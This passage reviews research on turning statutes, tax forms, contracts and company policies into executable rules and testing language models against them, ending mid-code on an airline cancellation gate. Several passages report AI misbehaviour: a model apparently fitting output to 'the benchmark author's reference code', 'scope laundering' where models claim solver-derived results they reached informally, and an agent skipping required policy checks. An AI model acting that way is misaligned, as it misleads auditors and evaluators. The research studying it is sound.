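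All six law students saw the ambiguity. One had the tool send student debtors to a lawyer instead of deciding. The other five made the courts' tests stricter when they rewrote them for a computer to apply. Half of the mixed teams used only *Brunner*, the harsher test. Many of the law students replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, about $30,000 for a household of four, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who earned more. One tool had users say whether they would be unable to afford food, water or "minimal basic necessities". Judges allow more than that, including small pleasures such as a television or a pet.

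The law students wanted a clear boundary, and the strictest available test had the clearest one. But a programmer can code "twice the poverty line" as easily as "the poverty line", so a rule doesn't have to be strict to be coded. Escher and colleagues leave open whether the same tendency toward strictness would appear with other vague phrases. If so, organisations that encode words like "hardship" will tend to refuse more people than they intend.

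### Why the teams missed their errors

Every team tested its tool, but the computer scientists ran most of the tests and were looking for software bugs. A tool passed if it did what its programmer expected, even when the programmer had misunderstood the law. The computer scientists had spent a median of 7 minutes on legal research, compared with 31 minutes for the law students. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. In one mixed team where the law student did take part, the programmer saw an error, tried slightly different inputs, and declared the error fixed when it did not come back, and the law student agreed to submit the tool.

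Afterwards, 16 of the 19 computer scientists and four of the six law students were willing to put their tool on a public advice website. Fifteen of the computer scientists, but none of the law students, would have let court clerks record its output as the official result of a case.

People who had both the statute and the code mostly failed to notice that the two didn't match. This is evidence against the idea that people will readily spot errors in rules they can read. It doesn't show what an auditor would find, though, because the teams were checking their own work and nobody had asked them to look for misreadings.

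Escher and colleagues describe other limits of the experiment. The participants were students and recent graduates, every session ended within four and a half hours, and everyone worked on the same US provision. The researchers did not require formal tests. They think these conditions resemble nonprofit projects and legal hackathons, and they warn against applying the results to companies with large budgets and years of experience, such as the makers of tax software. A tool counted as faulty if it mishandled any combination of debts, so the figure of 13 faulty tools out of 15 is not an error rate per case.

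### Three coders and the Copyright Act

Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, measured how similar the rules were when several people encoded the same text. The coders were three legally trained research assistants who already worked together on a project about encoding Australian law. Over two weeks in late 2020, they encoded sections of the Copyright Act 1968 in Turnip, a language for writing rules with obligations, permissions and exceptions. In Turnip, a coder defines "atoms", which are statements that can be true or false, and then combines them into if-then rules.

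In the first week, the coders worked alone on four exceptions to copyright, such as copying for research or for news reporting. At the start of the second week, they met for two hours to agree on a list of atoms. They then worked alone again, on three other sections about what copyright covers and what infringes it.

The researchers scored each pair of coders by dividing the number of items they shared by the average number in their two files. If one coder wrote 60 atoms and another wrote 40, and 10 were identical, the score would be 10/50, or 20%. The averages over the three pairs were:

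| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Atoms, after clean-up | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after clean-up | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The increase in the first row is the main result, but it is less impressive than it looks, because people who have just agreed on a list of names will naturally use the same names. Witt and colleagues also say they can't compare the weeks directly, because the sections changed between them. The similarity of the rules, which decide cases, barely changed. In the second week, one pair of coders had about one rule in common and the other two pairs had none.

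Much of the disagreement was stylistic. The researchers standardised the names, removed words such as "the", put verbs in the present tense and repaired rules that wouldn't run. This clean-up alone raised the first week's score for atoms from 4% to 40%. The score also counts some valid, equivalent rules as different. For a right that does not extend to computer programs, for example, one coder added "not a computer program" as a condition, while another wrote a general rule and a separate exception.

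Other differences could change a decision. One coder wrote "research or study" as a single atom, while another split it into eight. An Australian court has considered research and study separately, so the single atom may be too coarse. The section that contains this exception also lists five matters that a decision-maker "shall" consider before calling a use fair, but one of the three coders left out the obligation to consider them. Only one of the three printed versions mentions how much of the work someone copied, although the others may have covered this in a separate rule. If they didn't, a majority vote among the coders would have kept the mistake.

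Agreement between coders is therefore not evidence that they are right. Two programmers who both type `< 30` for the shop's 30-day deadline agree, but both are wrong. Witt and colleagues don't claim to know how well the encodings match the Act, because only a court can settle what the Act means, and Australian courts don't advise on hypothetical cases. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) makes the same point about grading language models, noting that there may be no true reference encoding where judges have final authority over what the law means.

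### A lower error rate

*An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better result. Participants encoded seven Italian legal texts in a logic similar to Turnip's, taking roughly two hours per page. When the researchers ran the rules on test scenarios, the average error rate was 6%, and the coders corrected most errors almost at once.

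The 6% applies to a selected group, however. Of the 30 people who took an introductory workshop, 23 of them lawyers, only 14 coded accurately enough in a trial to continue. Those 14 then read and corrected one another's code before the tests. They also encoded the test scenarios, so a misunderstanding could affect a rule and its test in the same way. Cristani and colleagues accept that the rate would probably rise if different people encoded the rules and the scenarios.

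The paper's worked example contains an error that the paper doesn't mention. Italy's criminal code punishes homicide with "no less than twenty-one years" in prison. The printed encoding, which the paper presents as one coder's actual translation, sets the sentence at exactly 21 years, turning a minimum into a fixed term. It also spells the name of the punishment in two different ways, so a solver running the rules as printed would never reach the sentence. The spelling may be a misprint, but the fixed term, which appears in a two-line rule, looks like a real encoding error.

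### Language models as encoders

Language models can now translate laws into code that runs. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) used GPT-4o to turn the data-breach laws of 13 US states into Python, and nearly all of the code compiled. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger used GPT-4.1 to write code for French tax law, and the code was syntactically valid 88.8% of the time. But a rule with the wrong condition can still be valid code, so these figures are weak evidence that the rules match the law.

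The Netherlands runs a website where people can check whether they need a permit for something that affects their surroundings, and the government has published the decision models behind it. One model determines whether the owner of a wind turbine must notify the authorities. The owner must do so if the turbine generates electricity, has a rotor wider than two metres, does not belong to a wind farm of three or more turbines, and is not in the North Sea. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, had GPT-5.1 write its own versions of 95 such models from the legal text behind them, then ran both sets on the same test scenarios and compared the results.

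On average, GPT-5.1's versions gave the same result as the government's in 51–53% of scenarios. That is poor, given that nearly half of the 95 models have a yes-or-no output, which a coin toss would match half of the time. GPT-5.1's versions were closer in structure to the government's when Graus supplied the list of inputs and outputs, but a similar structure did not guarantee similar results, so a reviewer who compares the structure of two encodings could be badly misled. Graus had switched off GPT-5.1's step-by-step reasoning, and newer language models are stronger, so the figure is probably out of date as a measure of what language models can do.

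Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, tested newer models on whether a company counts as a small or medium enterprise under Korean law on a given date. Listed companies state their status in their annual reports, which gave Bae 10,901 yearly answers from people who had no part in the encoding. Bae also wrote a set of rules by hand. Rules that Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote from exactly the right provisions agreed with Bae's rules 98.9% of the time, but with the companies' statements only 89.0%.

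The gap arises because Bae's rules match the companies' statements only 89.1% of the time. The model reproduced Bae's reading of the law almost perfectly, including in cases where the companies read it differently, so it would have looked nearly flawless if graded against Bae's rules alone. Most of the cases were also easy. About two-thirds of the answers were "yes", and the model scored 86.6% against the companies' statements without seeing any legal text.

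The hard cases depended on a clause outside the main text. When Korea replaced its size limits in 2015, a provision at the end of the amending decree let companies that had qualified under the old limits keep their status until 31 March 2018. For 2015, rules that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote with this provision matched 93.5% of the affected companies' statements, while rules it wrote from a fixed list of the main provisions matched 34.8%. A reviewer who had read only the main text would be unlikely to notice the omission by reading the code, because the code would look complete.

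Testing these models takes some care. Bae discarded a first round of runs after finding the names of evaluation files in 33 of 78 logs. In a related test on German hospital rules, a model's working notes included speculation about "the benchmark author's reference code", which suggests that the model was fitting its output to the grader instead of the law.

### Working together line by line

Putting lawyers and programmers on the same team mostly failed in Escher and colleagues' experiment, although it is the most common advice. The mixed team that succeeded worked differently from the rest. Its law student kept returning to the statute, read court decisions aloud and asked what each program file did. The team structured its design as "if" and "else if" statements, and the finished tool assembled its advice from a separate piece for each debt. The team's programmer later refused to let the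 tool decide court cases.

The successful pair of computer scientists also argued about the law. One doubted the other's reading, looked up the provision and found a consumer law organisation's explanation that corrected the mistake. Pairs who divided up the legal reading never had such arguments, because each person accepted what the other reported. Discussion seems to help, but the evidence comes from two teams, and the better teams may just have talked more. Witt and colleagues recommend pair coding, in which one person writes and the other reviews each line as it appears. They found it useful in their project but did not measure its effect on errors.

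### Languages built for statutes

Another remedy is to use a programming language whose structure follows the law's. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko designed Catala this way because statutes usually state a general rule and then add exceptions. The shop's hardship exception, with its annual cap, follows the same pattern. In ordinary code, a programmer has to merge the rule and its exceptions into one formula or put the tests in the right order. Catala lets the programmer write each exception separately, beside the sentence of the law it represents, so a lawyer can check one sentence at a time. If two exceptions conflict and neither has priority, the program reports an error instead of picking one.

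Teams using Catala have had good results. In Bae's review of earlier work, a Catala version of France's family benefits matched the official simulator and revealed a rule that another encoding, OpenFisca, had left out. But experts wrote these programs, so it's hard to tell how much the language helped. Turnip also supports exceptions, but one of the two copyright coders still wrote "not a computer program" into the main rule. Coders can still misread a statute even when the language makes it easier to follow.

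### Test cases from someone else

The evidence is strongest for test cases whose expected answers come from an independent source. Testing the bankruptcy tools on a single debtor with two kinds of debt would have exposed most of their errors, but only to a tester who knew the right answer. Bae also reports that Mlang, a program that runs the French tax administration's rules, passed all 476 usable test cases that the administration's lawyers had written for 2018.

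Records of real decisions can reveal errors that the coder would never think to test for. Adding the transitional provision to Bae's hand-written rules raised their agreement with the companies' statements for 2015–2017 from 83–86% to 89–90%. The statements also helped Bae choose between two readings of when a three-year grace period begins. The two readings gave different answers in 370 cases, and the statements matched the earlier start in 280 of them.

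Real records also contain errors. The companies judged their own status, and some apparently repeated the previous year's sentence. On one disputed clause, the statements supported Bae's reading by 130 to 59, but the split had been close until Bae corrected mistakes in how a program had extracted the answers from the reports. Bae also examined 60 of the remaining disagreements. About a third pointed to ownership requirements that the hand-written rules had left out, which is another coverage gap. Many of the rest came from missing facts, such as a grace period that a company had used before the data began.

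### Recording interpretive choices

The last remedy is to write down each choice that the text left open. Witt and colleagues' coders put an asterisk in the description of any atom that needed human judgement, with a note on what to check. For the news exception, this was the case law on what counts as "reporting news". Such notes take little effort to write and help reviewers find the doubtful places. But coders can record only the choices they notice, so the nine teams that saw nothing ambiguous in "undue hardship" would not have written a note about it.

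Comparing independent encodings can uncover choices that nobody noticed. Suppose two programmers encode the shop's policy, writing T for "in time", U for "unused" and H for "hardship":

- Programmer 1: (T ∧ U) ∨ H
- Programmer 2: (T ∨ H) ∧ U

The formulas look alike, but a solver can search for every case where they give different answers. They differ only when a customer in hardship returns a used item (H ∧ ¬U). Programmer 1 thought that hardship waives both conditions, and Programmer 2 thought it waives only the deadline. The refunds manager can now decide which reading was meant.

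Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine language models each turn the same ten provisions of EU law into code. Another model turned selected disagreements between the encodings into short stories that a legal expert could judge. Encodings that shared most of their structure still disagreed on many cases. The models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act bans a system that sorts people by race for law enforcement, a point on which legal commentators are also divided. The method relies on a language model to match conditions that mean the same thing in two encodings, and Vernie and Grabmair could not verify those matches. It also cannot detect a mistake that all the encoders make.

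Italy's electoral law does not fully determine how to turn votes into seats, so a programmer who turns it into code must choose a reading. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) applied competing readings to the votes cast in 2022 and found that this choice, which can go unrecorded, changes who enters parliament.

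## Encoded rules and language models compared on tax and contract questions

An organisation with its rules in code still receives its cases as ordinary text. It can have a language model translate each case into facts for a solver to decide, or give the model the written rules and ask for the answer directly. Researchers have compared the two approaches on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with an answer key. Most of this work uses US tax law, where the answer is usually a number.

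### From a case description to a tax bill

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) give a typical case in *Solving versus Verifying*. Alice earned $39,212 in 2017 and Bob earned nothing. They married on 3 February 2017 and filed separate returns. The question is how much tax Alice owes for 2017.

First, a language model turns the text into facts. In the notation that Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, ask their models to use, the result would look roughly like this:

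```
income_(i1).    agent_(i1, alice).  amount_(i1, 39212).  start_(i1, "2017-12-31").
marriage_(m1).  agent_(m1, alice).  agent_(m1, bob).     start_(m1, "2017-02-03").
```

The first line describes Alice's income of $39,212, labeled i1 and dated the end of 2017. The model must leave out anything that follows from the statute's rules, such as the standard deduction.

Next, a program combines these facts with the tax statute, which people have already translated into Prolog, and runs a query for Alice's tax. The solver works backwards from the query. To calculate the tax it needs her taxable income, which depends on her deductions and exemptions, and so on until it reaches the facts that the model wrote. It then subtracts $7,000 from her income, taxes the first $18,450 of the rest at 15% and the remaining $13,762 at 28%, and returns $6,621.

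In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026), the system abstains if the Prolog program fails to run or takes longer than ten seconds, and the case goes to a tax professional. This catches broken translations, but if the model writes 32,912 instead of 39,212, the program runs normally and gives the wrong tax.

### One hundred tax cases

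Jurayj and colleagues used SARA, a public benchmark built on nine sections of the US tax code. Its creators edited the sections to remove ambiguity, wrote 376 short cases, and translated both the sections and the cases into Prolog by hand. In 100 of the cases, the question is how much tax someone owes, and the answer must be correct to the dollar.

The researchers tried three methods. In the first, the model reads the statute and the case and calculates the tax directly. In the second, it writes a Prolog program containing both the rules and the facts. In the third, it writes only the facts, and the solver applies the hand-encoded statutes to them. Here the model also sees the five most similar cases with their correct translations.

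| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5, writes rules and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| GPT-5, hand-encoded statutes | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 48 | 52 | 0 | $532.84 |
| GPT-4.1, writes rules and facts | 39 | 31 | 30 | $228.89 |
| GPT-4.1, hand-encoded statutes | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |

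With the hand-encoded statutes, GPT-5 made 9 errors instead of 24. GPT-4.1, an older model that does not reason at length before it answers, improved from 48 correct answers to 87. It was poor at calculating tax but as good as GPT-5 at writing down facts.

The human encoding matters a lot. When GPT-5 had to write the rules itself, it got only 53 cases right, far fewer than when it answered directly. The third method also had the advantage of five worked examples, which the direct method lacked. Jurayj and colleagues warn that the results with and without hand-encoded statutes are not directly comparable, because someone had to encode the statutes first.

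In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) had models write both the rules and the facts in Prolog for difficult cases in several areas of law. The results depended heavily on the model and the task. On 35 hard tax cases, GPT-5.1 scored 44.0% with Prolog and 15.9% when answering directly, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 21.9% with Prolog and 41.2% directly. On airline baggage fees, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 6% with either method, but 85.8% when the prompt included worked examples of Prolog programs.

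Dou and colleagues also tested models on real decisions from a US immigration appeals office, where officials weigh several factors at once. GPT-5.1 did slightly better when it answered directly than when it wrote Prolog, scoring 71.5 against 65.9 on a measure that gives accepted and dismissed appeals equal weight. There were only 28 hard appeals, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Across the benchmark, models abstained more often but gave fewer wrong answers when they wrote Prolog.

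### What a wrong tax bill costs

A count of errors treats a mistake of $2 like a mistake of $20,000. Jurayj and colleagues therefore estimated what each system would cost a company that promised to cover its customers' losses. If y is the correct tax and ŷ is the system's answer, a case costs

- ŷ − y, if the system overstates the tax;
- 0.2 × (y − ŷ), if it understates the tax by more than $5,000 or 10% of y, whichever is larger;
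- $270, if it abstains;
- nothing otherwise.

The company's cost per case is the average over all 100 cases. The 20% is the US penalty for a substantial understatement of tax, and the $270 is what the average American spends on filing a tax return, according to the US tax authority.

With the hand-encoded statutes, GPT-5 answered 86 of 100 cases correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 87, but GPT-5 costs $15.78 per case and GPT-4.1 costs $247.99. The difference comes from how expensive their errors were. Each model abstained five times at $270 per abstention, which adds $13.50 per case to both figures. The rest is the cost of errors. GPT-5's nine errors cost $228 in total, about $25 each, while GPT-4.1's eight errors cost $23,449, about $2,900 each.

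One or two very large errors probably account for most of GPT-4.1's figure. Its 90% margin of error is ±$341.76, which is larger than the figure, so a different set of 100 cases could reverse the ranking. GPT-5's margin is ±$10.34.

Jurayj and colleagues also ran each model twice and accepted an answer only if both runs agreed. GPT-4.1 then abstained 14 times, made five errors and cost $40.08 per case. The nine additional abstentions added $24.30 per case but removed errors worth $232.21. For GPT-5, the same check only added cost. It removed three of the nine errors, but the cost of errors stayed at $2.28 per case, so those three had apparently cost nothing. The five extra abstentions raised the total to $29.28. Abstention saves money when it prevents errors that cost more than the abstentions, and an organisation can't tell whether it does from the error rate alone.

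Oddly, the formula assigns no cost to telling someone who owes $4,000 that they owe nothing. It also leaves out the cost of encoding the statutes, which can be large. Direct File, the US government's free tax-filing system, cost $16 million and took more than two years to build. If each return saved the difference between $270 and $15.78, an encoding at that price would pay for itself after about 63,000 returns.

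### Abstaining when the facts conflict

A system should also abstain when the facts supplied don't decide a case. Sadowski and Chudziak tested whether language models do this by altering 91 SARA cases, either removing a figure that the calculation needed or adding a sentence that contradicted another. The contradictory version of Alice's case says that she and Bob filed jointly and also that they filed separately. The researchers instructed each model to return nothing if the facts didn't determine the answer.

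When a figure was missing, the four models that were accurate on the original cases almost never gave the original answer, but they did not always abstain. Qwen3.7-Plus abstained in only 27% of these cases and often answered $0. When two facts conflicted, however, the four models abstained in at most 15% of cases and gave the original answer in 63% to 76%. For Alice, GPT-5 mini answered $6,621, as if the second sentence weren't there.

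When Sadowski and Chudziak used a separate call to ask each model only whether the facts were sufficient and consistent, the same four models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. Having the system abstain whenever this call reported a contradiction raised abstention on contradictory cases to between 70% and 83% across all six models tested. It reduced accuracy on the original cases by at most 5.1 percentage points.

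This check is narrow. In cases with nothing wrong, the models reported a missing fact 80% of the time, often because the description didn't mention something like blindness or itemised deductions. An organisation that also abstained on those reports would send most of its cases to people. For the four accurate models, the check caught only 30% to 59% of conflicts about dependents. Some of these conflicts weren't strict contradictions, since someone can have a child who does not legally count as a dependent. None of the six models is a current flagship, and newer ones may detect more.

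A system that uses a solver can still miss a contradiction in the description of a case. A programmer can write a rule that makes the system abstain if the facts contain both a joint and a separate return. But the language model writes the facts, and it may record only one of the two returns. The summary of available facts in Kordjamshidi and colleagues' prompt includes a joint return but no separate return, so a model that follows it may have no way to record the contradiction. The derivation would then look normal, so a reviewer who wants to find such cases has to read the original description as well.

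### Altered rules and altered cases

SARA has been public since 2020, so newer models may have seen its questions during training. To test this, Kordjamshidi and colleagues gave models a multiple-choice quiz in which one option was the exact wording of a SARA case and others were close paraphrases. A high score suggests that a model has memorised some of the benchmark. After a correction for guessing and for models' preference for certain answer positions, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90%, while the older GPT-4o scored between 24% and 29%.

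The researchers then altered numbers in both the text and the Prolog version of the statute, and changed the numbers in the cases by up to 30%. For questions without calculations, they changed only the wording. The table gives GPT-5's accuracy in per cent, with both rules and cases altered in the first two rows.

| Type of question | Direct, original | Direct, altered | Solver, original | Solver, altered |
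|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this claim about an amount true? | 98 | 73 | 95 | 95 |
| How much tax is due? | 80 | 74 | 83 | 89 |
| Is this claim true? (no calculation) | 90 | 90 | 81 | 82 |

Memorisation may not fully explain the first row, which is the most striking. The false claims in the altered cases differed from the correct tax by only 1% to 5%, so a model had to calculate almost exactly to reject them. GPT-5 calculated the altered tax bills correctly 74% of the time, and it judged the altered claims correctly about as often. It may have scored 98% on the original claims partly from memory and partly because the false ones were easier to reject.

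On questions about how much tax someone owed, direct accuracy fell by only 6 points for GPT-5 and by 16 for GPT-5.1. Accuracy could also fall with the solver, as it did from 85% to 70% when o4-mini was the translator. The solver calculates the same way whatever the numbers are, so the errors must have come from the translation. Still, all 12 models did better on the altered tax bills with the solver than without it.

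On questions without calculations, such as whether someone is a dependent, all 12 models did better answering directly than translating the case into facts for the solver. The solver helps little when there is no arithmetic, and the translation adds chances for error. For example, the prompt tells models that in a "son" fact the agent is the child, while in a "father" fact the agent is the parent. If a model mixes these up, it records Alice as her own son's child, and the solver then applies the rules on dependents correctly to the wrong facts. A reviewer would have to read the facts to catch this mistake, but that is easier than finding a mistake inside a model's calculation.

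### An answer key made from the encoded statute

SARA's answer key comes from the hand-encoded statutes. Kordjamshidi and colleagues likewise computed their new answers by running the altered Prolog rules. These tests therefore can't reveal encoding errors, and a system that repeated one would be marked correct.

If the shop used its program with the `< 30` error to produce a benchmark's answer key, the key would list "refuse" for an unused coat returned on day 30. The solver uses the same rule, so its answer would be marked correct. A language model that used the phrase "within 30 days" to reach the correct answer, "refund", would be marked wrong.

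The 95% for the solver with GPT-5 therefore measures how well GPT-5 writes down facts for a given encoding, not how well the encoding matches the law. Mismatches between the encoding and the law caused most of the trouble in Bae's Korean data and in the student teams' bankruptcy tools. SARA's creators had also removed the ambiguities from the statute, so nobody had to interpret a phrase like "undue hardship".

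### Newer models and accountants' answers

A fairer comparison needs reference answers from someone who didn't use the encoding. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) provides 51 US tax returns with expected results written by certified accountants. When it appeared, the best models calculated fewer than a third of the federal returns correctly.

Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, used these returns to test newer models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. They had the models encode 26 federal and state tax forms and the official instructions, rather than the statute. Each line of a form became a separate function, and the whole program had more than 10,000 lines of code. The system then ran the program on sample returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, and compared the results line by line. If a line was wrong, the language model rewrote that function and the system tried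 again. The researchers ran the program on the accountants' returns only after this process was finished.

For the 2025 tax year, GPT-6 completed 38% of returns without an error when it answered directly and 66% when it could also search the web. The forms that GPT-6 encoded in a single attempt produced 95% of returns correctly, and all of them after repairs. The percentages suggest that the researchers scored direct answers on 50 returns and encoded forms on 40. Even if GPT-6 had failed all ten extra returns, its score with web search on the other 40 would be 82.5%, which is still lower than the encoded forms' 95%.

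This is the best evidence for encoding, because an encoding error would have produced a wrong return. It also reverses the earlier result that models do poorly when they write the rules themselves, at least for the strongest model. Claude Opus 5.5's first attempt got only 52.5% of returns right, though repairs raised this to between 85% and 95%, depending on the method. GPT-6's first encoding of the 2024 forms got every return right, but repairing it with a general debugging procedure lowered that to 86.3%.

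Tax forms are easy to encode, as Han, Takashima and colleagues acknowledge. The government has already turned the statute into numbered lines with instructions for ordinary taxpayers, so most of the interpretation is done. The test returns behind the perfect score also ran only about 73% of the branches, the alternative paths through the rules, so roughly a quarter could contain errors that the tests would not reveal.

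To look for such errors, the researchers picked 50 lines at random and used an AI coding tool either to prove that Claude Opus 5.5's encoding always gave the same result as the reference encoding or to find a case where it didn't. The proof succeeded for 43 lines. The model's encoding was wrong in six of the other seven, and the reference was wrong in the seventh, where it gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit although the instructions allowed $200,000.

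One of the six errors was a missing colon. The function for a Virginia tax exemption looked up the spouse's date of birth under `SpouseDOB`, while the input file used `SpouseDOB:`. The program never found the date, so it never counted a spouse as 65 or older. The rest of the function looks sensible, and a tax expert could easily read and approve it.

Another drawback of direct answers for an auditor is that a company can change the model behind a name, while a file of rules stays the same until someone edits it. Simpson and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same insurance cases with the same prompt in March and April 2026, and its accuracy rose from 96.6% to 100% with no announced change of version. By April, an audit from March would have described a system that no longer existed.

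Simpson and colleagues also report a perfect score for their rule engine on 225 cases, but this score measures consistency with the rules they encoded, so it has the same weakness as SARA's answer key. Their test on 949 cases from LegalBench, a public collection of legal questions with independent answers, is more informative. The engine beat all three language models they compared it with, by as much as 41 percentage points. But the company chose the nine tasks, and some of GPT-5.4's poor results came from the format of the prompt.

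### What a contract leaves unsaid

Contracts are harder to encode than tax forms because their readers infer much that the text leaves unstated. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) uses a public dataset based on 607 real nondisclosure agreements. Each example pairs a clause with a statement, and the task is to decide whether the clause implies the statement (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The original labels reflect how people interpret contracts.

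Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples by strict logic. A clause entails a statement only if the clause cannot be true while the statement is false, and rules it out only if the two cannot both be true. Every other pair is neutral. This changed 109 labels, 71 of them from entailment to neutral.

In one example, a clause requires the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. It doesn't logically follow that the recipient may not use the information for purposes other than those stated in the agreement, because the clause doesn't say that the agreement states the purpose. Most readers would probably draw that inference anyway. Even people trained in formal reasoning found such cases hard, and the two annotators agreed on only 81% of labels.

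An encoder has to write these unstated assumptions down or the solver won't use them. Language models often wrote down the wrong ones. For a clause about returning materials on request, one model added rules that weren't in the text, about permissions and about obligations that outlast the contract. A reader of the formal version could see the extra rules but might well assume they came from the contract.

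The researchers compared several ways of classifying the examples. A model could answer directly, or translate the clause and statement into logic for a solver called Z3 to decide. It could also translate them and then report the classification itself, under a prompt that told it to run the solver. Accuracy in per cent was:

| Model | Direct | Z3 decides | Model reports the formal result |
|---|---|---|---|
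| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 74.5 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 45.3 | 64.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 60.3 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 48.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 42.1 | 58.6 |

Only Claude did better with the Z3 solver than when answering directly. Always picking the most common label would score 48%, more than either DeepSeek or Llama scored with Z3. Part of the reason is that some of their code didn't work. After three rounds of corrections, 23.6% of DeepSeek's programs and 28.7% of Llama's were still invalid, compared with none of Claude's.

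Answers produced with the solver were also more cautious. Claude read an implication into a neutral clause in 20.3% of examples when it answered directly, but in only 3.9% when it used Z3. This caution is useful if a "neutral" answer sends the contract to a lawyer, but it can also lead to missed implications. DeepSeek with the solver missed a real implication in 21.5% of examples, which usually indicates that the translation had left something out. The new labels also favour the solver because they follow its definition of implication. Under the original labels, this caution would have lowered the solver's score more.

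The last column of the table looks best for most models, but it has a serious problem. In many cases the model reported that the clause implied or contradicted the statement, while Z3 returned neutral for the same formal version. The model had reached its conclusion informally and presented it as formally derived. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". Its rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen (28.6% excluding invalid programs).

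This is worse for an audit than an ordinary unfaithful explanation, because a reviewer has good reason to trust a solver's result without checking it. The simple remedy is for the organisation to store the solver's own output and never accept a language model's report of it.

### Policies that a model has and has not seen

A company could also train a model on its policies instead of encoding them. *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studies a Korean business assistant with 27 billion parameters. Given a written policy and a customer's request, the assistant must choose one of seven actions, such as answering, calling a tool, asking for confirmation, passing the case to a person or refusing.

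On 2,800 cases like those in its training data, the model chose correctly 93.46% of the time when it reasoned first and wrote out a structured answer, which took about nine seconds. It scored 94.14% when it picked an action immediately, which took less than a tenth of a second. After a restart, 3.00% of the decisions made with reasoning changed, compared with 0.29% of those made without it. An auditor who reran 1,000 decisions made with reasoning would therefore find about 30 that no longer matched the record, even though nobody had changed the model or the policy.

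Reasoning made the model much more accurate on unfamiliar policies. In 300 new cases built by the researchers, the model chose correctly 70.7% of the time without reasoning and 88.0% with it, a gain of 17.3 percentage points (95% interval 12.3 to 23.0). Some cases came in pairs that differed in one decisive condition. In one pair, a customer asks how an insurance claim is going, and the model should answer if the notes already contain the latest status and look it up if they don't. The model got both cases right in 36.7% of the 30 pairs without reasoning and 80.0% with it.

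The researchers then tested whether better training could replace reasoning. They trained some versions of the model on extra examples of three difficult distinctions, such as when to answer and when to call a tool. Other versions got the same amount of ordinary training data. When the model did not reason, the extra examples improved accuracy on two of the three distinctions, by 17.5 and 20.0 percentage points. Neither group had extra examples of a fourth distinction, between refusing a request and passing it to a person. The specially trained versions scored 4.4 points higher on it, with an interval from −3.7 to +12.6. Only 45 cases tested this distinction, so the result is compatible with either no transfer or a useful gain.

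Some of the improvement may have come from the specially trained versions simply learning to call tools more often, since calling a tool was the right action in 37.8% of the special examples but only 11.1% of the ordinary ones.

The model's confidence is a poor guide to when it should abstain. Han, Kang and colleagues tried a version that reasoned only when the quick answer had low confidence. This version scored 85.7% while reasoning on half the cases, but on unfamiliar policies the quick answers were often wrong despite high confidence.

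The experiment didn't test a system of explicit rules. A hidden program computed the correct action for each of the 300 cases from a list of conditions, and other language models wrote the accompanying text. Given the correct conditions, that program would score 100% by definition. Han, Kang and colleagues caution that a model could do well on such constructed policies but badly on a real company's documents.

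## Encoded company policies tested on AI agents and contract review

Companies increasingly let language models act for customers as well as answer them. An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, which are programs that look up a booking, cancel it or pay a refund. The company gives the agent a written policy. In the simplest arrangement, the company includes the policy in the agent's instructions and the model applies it. Alternatively, the company turns parts of the policy into explicit rules, and a program checks each proposed action against them before it happens. Researchers call this program a gate or a guard.

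### How tau-bench scores an agent

Most tests of these arrangements use tau-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues released in 2024, or its successor tau²-bench, which Barres, Dong and colleagues released in 2025. The agent talks to a customer simulated by another language model and uses tools to change a mock company database. Tau²-bench has 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks. Some involve requests that the policy allows, and others involve requests that the agent should refuse. The agent passes a task only if the database ends up in the right state and the run passes any additional checks on the conversation.

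Agents often succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so the benchmark also reports pass^k, the chance that k separate attempts all succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials, its score on that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. An agent that succeeds in four of five trials scores 80% for k = 1, 60% for k = 2 and zero for k = 5.

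An agent can complete a task successfully and still breach policy. For example, it might cancel a booking without first checking that it qualified, even though it did. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 skipped a required lookup before 33.8% of the changes it made on airline tasks that called for action. Evaluations therefore need separate measures of task completion, policy compliance and legitimate actions that a gate wrongly blocks.

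### One airline rule, from sentence to blocked call

The benchmark's airline allows a customer to cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline cancelled the flight, or if the ticket is in business class, or if travel insurance covers the customer's reason. If the customer has already flown part of the trip, the agent must refuse and transfer the case to a person. In simplified code, the check would be:

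```
before cancel_reservation(b):
    reject if the customer has flown any part of b
    allow  if hours_since_booking(b) <= 24
    allow  if the airline cancelled a flight in b
    allow  if cabin(b) = business
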